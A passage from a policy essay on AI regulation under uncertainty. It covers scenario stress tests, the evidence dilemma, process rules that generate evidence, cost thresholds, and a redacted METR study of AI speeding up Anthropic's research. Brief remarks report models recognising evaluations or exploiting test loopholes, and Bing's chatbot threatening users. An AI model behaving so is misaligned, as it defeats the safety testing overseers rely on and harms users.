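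Regret, as in Manski's rule, is the gap between a choice and the best choice for that future. The third programme is never the cheapest, but it is always within £40 million of the cheapest. Someone who expects gradual progress and someone who expects fast progress could both accept it without settling their disagreement.

GO-Science recommends a simpler form of this. It asks officials to test a policy against all five scenarios, note where it fails and look for actions that help in several of them. This is a good use for scenarios without probabilities, and even a reason to leave the numbers out. If Take-Off were labelled 5% likely, officials might skip it and never find out that their plan would fail in it. GO-Science admits that using scenarios "to some extent requires suspending disbelief".

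The UK set has five scenarios, far fewer than the hundreds of futures in Lempert's method. If a policy fails only when AI improves quickly and few firms adopt it, testing the policy against the UK scenarios would not reveal the failure, because capability and adoption mostly rise together in them. GO-Science acknowledges that the two could diverge.

### Where a stress test still needs weights

In the example, the programme that is ready to expand costs £20 million more than the small one if progress slows and £10 million more if it continues, but it saves £160 million if progress accelerates. On average, it is worth the extra cost if the chance of acceleration is above a threshold between 6% and 11%, depending on how likely the other two futures are. If the true chance is 1%, the government would do better to spend the money on something else.

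Judging whether a probability is above the threshold is still much easier than estimating it. An expert who believes 15% and one who believes 60% don't have to agree, because both are above the threshold. The small METR pilot, with medians of 8% and 20% for one kind of acceleration, suggests that some forecasters would be close to the threshold and others clearly above it. Lempert and his colleagues also use probabilities this way, bringing them in at the end to judge whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to justify the cost.

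Choosing which scenarios to include is a form of weighting. Leaving one out gives it a weight of zero, and under this rule, including an extreme one can let it determine the decision. Without the acceleration column, the small programme is easily the best choice. Suppose the government instead keeps that column and adds a fourth future, so disruptive that the small programme costs £5 billion, the large one £4 billion and the expandable one £4.5 billion. The large programme then has the smallest maximum regret, however improbable the fourth future is.

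Every department can name a scenario in which its programme would be valuable, but a finance ministry can't pay for all of them. It has to compare protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks with protection against floods or pandemics. It often has estimated probabilities for floods and pandemics. If the AI scenarios have none, the ministry will either guess them or give AI whatever money is left.

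The health department's exercise shows how easily planners can give a scenario zero weight without meaning to. Its officials wrote that the question for them was "not whether advanced AI will exist" but how the country would use it. Demanding scenarios are useful for finding out whether hospitals could keep up with rapid change, but they are a poor test of plans that rely on AI. If a health service trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans, the plan might work well in all three of the chosen scenarios. It would fail in Slow Burn, one of the two scenarios the department set aside, where public opposition keeps AI out of some sensitive work, including healthcare.

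## The evidence dilemma

A finance ministry that has no probabilities for its AI scenarios might decide to wait for better evidence. The Safety Report and the UN panel both warn that waiting is also risky. They call this problem the evidence dilemma, because a policy made before the evidence arrives may be wrong, but one delayed until then may come too late.

### Three versions of the warning

The January 2025 Safety Report warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI capabilities suddenly leapt ahead. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too soon risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", while one that waits for conclusive data may expose the public to serious harm.

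Both editions describe a drawback to acting early and another to waiting, but the drawbacks have changed. The word "unnecessary" in the earlier edition covered the case in which a government acts against a danger that never arrives, which is a natural worry for someone who expects gradual progress. The 2026 summary drops the word and warns instead about a rule that doesn't work but stays in force. It also no longer says that waiting may make the risk impossible to reduce.

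The United Nations panel writes that policymakers need evidence for important decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". This implies that acting early is also risky, since a decision made without evidence may be a bad one, but the panel states only the risk of waiting and does not mention that a hasty rule could do lasting damage. The panel also describes only one path for AI, towards exponential acceleration. Both choices make delay look more dangerous than it does in the Safety Report.

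People who disagree about regulation can all accept the Safety Report's version of the dilemma, because it doesn't say whether acting too early or waiting too long would be worse. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University were both in the 2026 writing group. A year earlier, Casper had sharply criticised an article by Bommasani on how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI.

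### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The idea is much older than today's AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote. By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. Governments could still have shaped the technology easily, but nobody knew what changes to ask for. Decades later everyone could see the traffic and pollution, but by then people had built their towns around the car, which made it much harder to change.

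Collingridge's explanation was that other things adapt to a technology once it spreads. Car makers designed engines for leaded petrol, for example, so removing the lead meant changing engines and refineries as well as the fuel.

Collingridge was mainly concerned with the social effects of a technology, which take time to appear. AI itself is also changing quickly, so a good study of one system's effects may be of little help in understanding the next system.

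He thought governments would often be wrong and should therefore prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to fix. He didn't conclude that they should act early or that they needed better forecasts.

### Testing the argument

The evidence dilemma depends on four claims:

1. Evidence about AI's risks arrives after the capabilities that cause them.
2. Acting early is costly or hard to undo.
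3. Acting late is costly or no longer possible.
4. No option avoids both costs.

If all four are true, a government can only choose which mistake to risk.

Evidence usually lags behind capability, and the lag matters more when progress is fast. A company has to release a system, people have to use it and researchers have to collect data before anyone can publish a study of its harms. Suppose this takes a year. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the systems on sale when the study comes out can handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as the systems in the study could. If it doubles every four months, they can handle tasks eight times as long.

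Some evidence comes before the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But they warn that such tests are becoming less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests.

Acting early can produce bad rules that last. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles with a red flag. The rule made some sense for heavy steam engines on roads full of horses. But Parliament didn't exempt light vehicles from having a person walk in front until 1896, when French and German firms were already selling cars. Other measures are easy to undo. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Legislators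 can also include an expiry date, so the risk of entrenchment depends a good deal on how they draft the law.

The claim that delay causes harm or makes action impossible depends the most on how fast AI advances. Some steps are irreversible at any pace. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no government can retrieve every copy. But for most measures, the effect of delay depends on how much AI changes while a government decides. The European Union's AI Act took 35 months to go from a proposal in April 2021 to a vote in the European Parliament in March 2024. In that time, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 32-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows more than 400-fold.

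Late action has sometimes worked well enough. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments didn't agree to cut the use of these gases until 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. The layer is now recovering. But ozone loss took decades, and industry could develop substitutes. If automating AI research compressed years of progress into months, governments would have much less time to act.

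The evidence dilemma is serious only if fast progress has a reasonable chance of happening. Someone who is confident that progress will be gradual can accept that evidence lags and that early rules may be bad, and conclude that governments should wait. The assessments don't estimate the chance of fast progress.

### Rules that produce evidence

The last claim, that no option avoids both drawbacks, is the easiest to dispute, because governments can do more than ban something or wait. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

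They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. For process rules they argue the opposite, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 measures, including these:

- Developers register their most advanced systems with the government.
- Developers assess the risks of those systems, and an independent organisation does so too.
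- Developers document their computing resources, security and shutdown procedures.
- Developers report serious incidents.
- The law protects whistleblowers.

By one count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 measures. The UK and the United States had each adopted one, a national AI institute. None of the seven governments in the count fully required independent risk assessments.

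Casper and colleagues also argue that a high bar for evidence is less neutral than it sounds. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. For example, it is easier to detect a model insulting an ethnic group than to find subtler bias in the associations it makes. A government that waits for proof will therefore learn first about the risks easiest to study, which may not be the worst.

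A clean record can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.

Their historical argument is weaker. They ask readers to guess which quotations come from the tobacco and fossil fuel debates and which from recent opponents of AI regulation. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this only shows that people use the same words whether their reasons for wanting more evidence are good or bad. One speaker is a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The evidence the doctor wanted largely existed, whereas forecasters are divided about fast AI progress.

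Casper and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that their measures would burden developers, and they reply that the leading companies have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later, and they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Both replies are reasonable. But Casper and colleagues also call the downside of registering large systems "practically negligible", and that wouldn't be true of every measure on their list. Detailed disclosure could reveal trade secrets, some of which might help competitors speed up their own research.

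Governments also need people who can interpret registries and risk assessments, which would otherwise do little for them. The United Nations panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

### What Bommasani and colleagues propose

Casper was criticising *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), an article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argued that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. It proposed four milestones, including a classification of risks and a blueprint of policy responses for different conditions.

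Casper and colleagues found these milestones so vague that existing work arguably met some of them already. They also pointed out that five of the 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. The article later gained a note that "several authors" had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Policymakers would have wanted to know about these affiliations, although they don't make the argument wrong.

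The follow-up is much closer to Casper's position. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science*, Bommasani and 19 co-authors argue that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it. They want companies to evaluate models before release and to be more open about their safety practices. They also want governments to monitor harm after release and to protect independent researchers from legal threats for testing AI systems. These proposals fit easily with the list of 15 measures.

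Casper and his co-authors worry most that companies will use the demand for evidence to delay regulation, while Bommasani and his co-authors put more emphasis on matching policy to what the research supports. But neither group thinks governments need proof of harm before asking for information, and neither says that weak evidence is enough to justify every rule.

California has followed roughly this route. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of experts for advice. Its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, also co-wrote the *Science* paper. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish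 their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

### The case for waiting

Some people would still rather wait. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what ordinary computer systems already pose. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a stake in the answer, but it is fair to ask how much danger AI adds, because a rule for chatbots would achieve little if a search engine already provides the same dangerous information.

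Much of the data on marginal risk belongs to AI companies, so a government that refuses to require disclosure until it understands the marginal risk may never get the data it needs to understand it.

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions", and that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They are right that the data is lacking, but that is not evidence that the risk is low. A government that declines to act because it lacks data is still behaving as though the probability were small.

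Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known defenders of the view that AI progress will be gradual, can answer that their advice doesn't require estimating the probability of rapid progress. In their writing on AI as a normal technology, they favour making society more resilient, for example with better defences against cyberattacks, which would be useful whether AI improves quickly or slowly. They also think governments should make reducing uncertainty a goal, so they too support gathering evidence.

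A third reason to wait is that a government will know more next year and can then write a better rule. Legislators regulating cars in 1905, for example, would probably have written a law about dust. This argument is strong, but only if the evidence will arrive in time.

### When disagreement changes the decision

A simple calculation shows when it matters who is right about the pace of AI. Suppose that acting early costs *C* whatever happens and protects a country completely, while being unprepared for fast progress costs *L*. If *p* is the probability of fast progress, waiting costs *pL* on average. Acting early is therefore cheaper when

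*p > C/L*

Meteorologists use the same rule to work out when a farmer should pay to protect a crop from frost.

In METR's pilot study, the forecasters' median estimates of the chance of a dramatic acceleration were 8% and 20%. In the table, these figures serve as the probability of fast progress.

| Cost of acting compared with loss | Act if the probability is above | Advice at 8% | Advice at 20% |
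|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 25% | Wait | Wait |
| 1 to 8 | 12.5% | Wait | Act |
| 1 to 50 | 2% | Act | Act |

If acting costs £1 billion and being unprepared costs £8 billion, waiting costs an average of £640 million at a probability of 8% and £1.6 billion at 20%. Acting is therefore worth the money under the higher forecast but not the lower one. The forecasts lead to different decisions only when the loss is between 5 and 12.5 times the cost of acting. An official can adopt a cheap measure, such as a reporting rule, against a large loss without settling the dispute. The dispute matters much more for expensive measures, such as limits on training.

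This illustration should not be used to set policy, because the pilot's question was about a particular acceleration before 2029, not about harm, and nobody knows the true costs. Early action may also fail. If it prevents only half of the loss, every threshold doubles, and at 1 to 8 waiting is the better choice under both forecasts.

People also disagree about the size of the loss, as the pilot's two groups did. Someone who thinks the loss would be only four times the cost of acting has a threshold of 25%, so accepting the 20% forecast wouldn't change their mind.

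The calculation so far assumes that a government that waits never gets a second chance. Suppose instead that there is a probability *q* that, if fast progress is coming, a clear warning arrives in time for the government to act at the original cost. Waiting then costs *p*[*qC* + (1 − *q*)*L*] on average, so acting now is cheaper when

*p > C / [qC + (1 − q)L]*

| Chance of a warning in time | Threshold at 1 to 8 | Threshold at 1 to 50 |
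|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 22% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 17% |

If the chance of a timely warning is even, waiting is the better choice under both forecasts at a ratio of 1 to 8. If the chance is 90%, waiting is better under only one of them, even at 1 to 50. The evidence dilemma is, in effect, the claim that a timely warning is unlikely. None of the official assessments estimates how unlikely, although this probability can matter as much as the probability of fast progress.

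The same calculation shows how much better evidence would be worth. Suppose that, with the same £1 billion measure and £8 billion loss, a monitoring scheme would raise the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 90%. For someone who puts the probability at 8%, the average cost of waiting would fall from £360 million to £136 million, so the scheme would be worth up to £224 million. For someone who puts it at 20%, the cost would fall from £900 million to £340 million, and the scheme would be worth up to £560 million. Both would pay £200 million for the scheme despite disagreeing about the probability. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would make the scheme less valuable.

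### Is the evidence missing or only private?

A warning is of little use to a government if only an AI company knows about it. The clearest recent warning comes from METR's study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

METR spent 11 weeks on the study, from August to October 2026. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

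The main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

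METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted confidential details that it said could help competitors move faster. The company left METR free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

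In late November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), is dated 4 December. In it, White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

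In August, the public version of an earlier Anthropic document described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed uncertainty that the public version left out. Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

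Companies use thresholds like this factor of two to decide when to take more precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

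Some relevant evidence was private even earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. The second Safety Report, released the same month, had to rely largely on published studies to describe AI research automation.

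In October, Google reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and found that AI is automating some parts of the research but humans remain involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. In late November, however, the News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

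The findings on Anthropic and Google could both be right. The companies may differ, or one may have started relying on AI for research sooner. "End-to-end" is also a demanding standard, because AI could speed up many steps without shortening the whole process if people still have to review the results. And Google assessed itself, while an outside group assessed Anthropic. Officials can't tell which explanation is correct because nobody has published the same measurements for both companies. A process rule could require every large developer to report a few indicators in the same way, such as growth in its models' scores on a common index and in its training compute.

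Full disclosure still wouldn't settle the disagreement. METR saw the private data, and its estimate was still very uncertain. Company data also can't establish whether the acceleration will compound, because that depends on future events. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will continue.

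The evidence on how fast AI research is going now is therefore largely private, while much of the evidence on where it will lead doesn't exist yet. Governments can do something about the private evidence. Anthropic's reason for secrecy deserves some weight, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could bring about the fast progress that worries people. But it justifies keeping the details only from competitors, not from every public body. Casper and colleagues propose that authorities see developers' full documents and the public sees redacted ones. A body with technical staff and secure systems, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be better suited to receive the full documents than a parliamentary committee. White mentions Anthropic's work with the institute but doesn't say whether the institute has seen the evidence that was redacted.

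Official assessors could also ask companies for the terms METR had: access to unpublished data and the right to disclose when a finding depended on material it could not publish. Readers still couldn't check such a finding, but they would know that the evidence existed and who had seen it.
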